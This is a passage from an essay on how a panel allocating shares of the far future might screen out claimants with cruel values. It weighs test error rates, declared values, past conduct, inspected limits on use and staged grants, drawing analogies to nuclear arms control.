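| Exclude those who fail two tests | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

A second test makes a large difference. A claimant who fails both has about a 77% chance of being harmful, so the panel should exclude it even if the two errors are equally bad. But the second test must look for something different from the first. If both are questionnaires, a good liar will pass both, and a harmless group with strange beliefs may fail both because of those beliefs. Finding two independent tests of a claimant's values would be difficult, but a questionnaire and a study of the claimant's past behaviour might be nearly independent.

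The result also depends on harmful claimants not learning to beat the test. Suppose they get better at lying, and the test now catches only half of them. It still flags about 50 harmless claimants, so the chance that a flagged claimant is harmful falls to about 9%, below the 10% line. Even a panel that considered wrongful inclusion nine times as bad should now either find a better test or ignore this one and admit everyone.

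Nobody knows how many claimants would be harmful. If it were 100 in 1,000 instead of 10, two-thirds of the claimants flagged by the original test would be harmful. If it were one in 1,000, only about 2% of them would be. Arms control analysts can count past weapons programmes, but there are no past divisions of the galaxies to count. Surveys would be a poor substitute, because people might answer differently if a share depended on their answers.

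The ratio of nine to one is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is far worse than happiness is good might choose 1,000 to one, and would then exclude flagged claimants even if only 2% of them were harmful. The harmless claimants also differ in importance. Suppose one of the 990 has the moral view that would make the future go best. That claimant would have a 5% chance of exclusion if the test's mistakes were random, but the chance could be much higher if the test tended to flag people for being strange. Excluding this claimant might be worse than all the other wrongful exclusions combined.

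### Excluding claimants for what they say

The simplest rule is to refuse any claimant whose declared values include cruelty. It works best against groups that are proud of their cruelty and would be ashamed to deny it, so no elaborate test is needed to identify them. Islamic State, for example, filmed its fighters burning prisoners alive and published the footage.

The rule fails mainly because it excludes cruel people who are honest and admits those who lie. Once claimants know the rule, they will soon declare only harmless values, and the panel will lose one of its few sources of information. The rule can also exclude people who would never act on what they say. Many religious people, for example, believe in hell but would be horrified at the idea of humans building one.

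### Excluding claimants for what they have done

A panel could ignore declarations and look at how each claimant has behaved. Behaviour is better evidence, especially when a group once had power over people it disliked and did not expect anyone to judge it later. If a group treated its prisoners decently for decades when it could have tortured them with impunity, that is good evidence of its values. A rule about conduct is also fairer than a personality test, which, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, may penalise people for innate traits they cannot change.

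The rule fails when the past is a poor guide to the future. A panel applying it in 1945 would have excluded Germany and Japan, both of which soon became democracies. It would also be little help in judging a new group, or one that had never had enough power to do much harm. The patient, self-controlled people who worry Althaus and Baumann might have spotless records. And if old crimes led to permanent exclusion, claimants would have the same reason as Iraq to destroy their files.

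Judges might also disagree about which conduct should count against a claimant. In 1816 William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, complained that his opponents called him a fanatic. A panel of slave owners might well have treated his refusal to compromise as a warning sign.

### Limiting what claimants may do

Another approach is to give every claimant a share but forbid certain uses of it, such as torture, and send inspectors to check. This resembles James Acton's proposal to judge states by their conduct instead of their motives. The panel would have to see what the sect was doing, but would not need to know what it wanted. The sect could have its temples, and harmless people with strange ideas would not have to explain themselves.

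This rule works best when a forbidden activity is large, slow and easy to tell apart from permitted ones. Its main weakness is that cruelty might be none of these. Future societies may contain digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. A building full of computers might look the same from outside whether the minds inside were happy or in agony. Asking them might not help, because their makers could design them never to complain, as Forethought notes. Inspectors would need a reliable way to recognise suffering in a mind unlike their own, and there isn't one yet.

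Enforcement would be difficult too. A clear breach might not lead to agreed action, as in Iran's case, particularly if the claimant was powerful or had settled far away. The limits could also be unfair, because a majority that could no longer exclude a minority might instead forbid whatever the minority most wanted to do.

### Starting small

Under staged grants, each claimant would begin with a small share and receive more after each period of good behaviour. Anyone the panel refused could appeal. If the first grant were 1% of a full share, a sect that turned to cruelty at once would have far fewer resources to use before the panel could stop it. Staging suits cases where the panel is unsure about a claimant and expects to learn more. It could also help the panel discover some of its wrongful exclusions, which would stay hidden under the other rules.

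Staging the grants fails against a claimant that can wait. The sect could behave well through every stage and pursue its real aims only after receiving the last grant. Roberts raised a similar worry about states that win the IAEA's trust. Staging would therefore catch impatient claimants but miss some of the most dangerous ones, unless the final grant still came with limits and inspections.

Appeals could also fail. Iraq had disarmed but could not prove it, and a claimant would find it even harder to show that it had no wish to be cruel. The panel could make appeals fairer by saying in advance what evidence it would accept, such as a set number of years of good conduct under inspection, and by keeping the refused shares in reserve until the appeal was over.

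Limits on use look like the best starting point, because they require the panel to judge actions instead of desires. Staged grants would make those limits safer by keeping each claimant's resources small while inspectors learned how to monitor it. The panel could use declarations and past conduct to decide whom to inspect most closely, since an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a wrongful exclusion. It could refuse only claimants that openly intended cruelty or would not accept any inspection. A claimant in the second group might only be protecting its secrets, so the panel should first offer it a confidential inspector. This approach assumes that inspectors can tell when someone is suffering. If they cannot, the panel would have to judge what claimants want, and its evidence about that is weakest.
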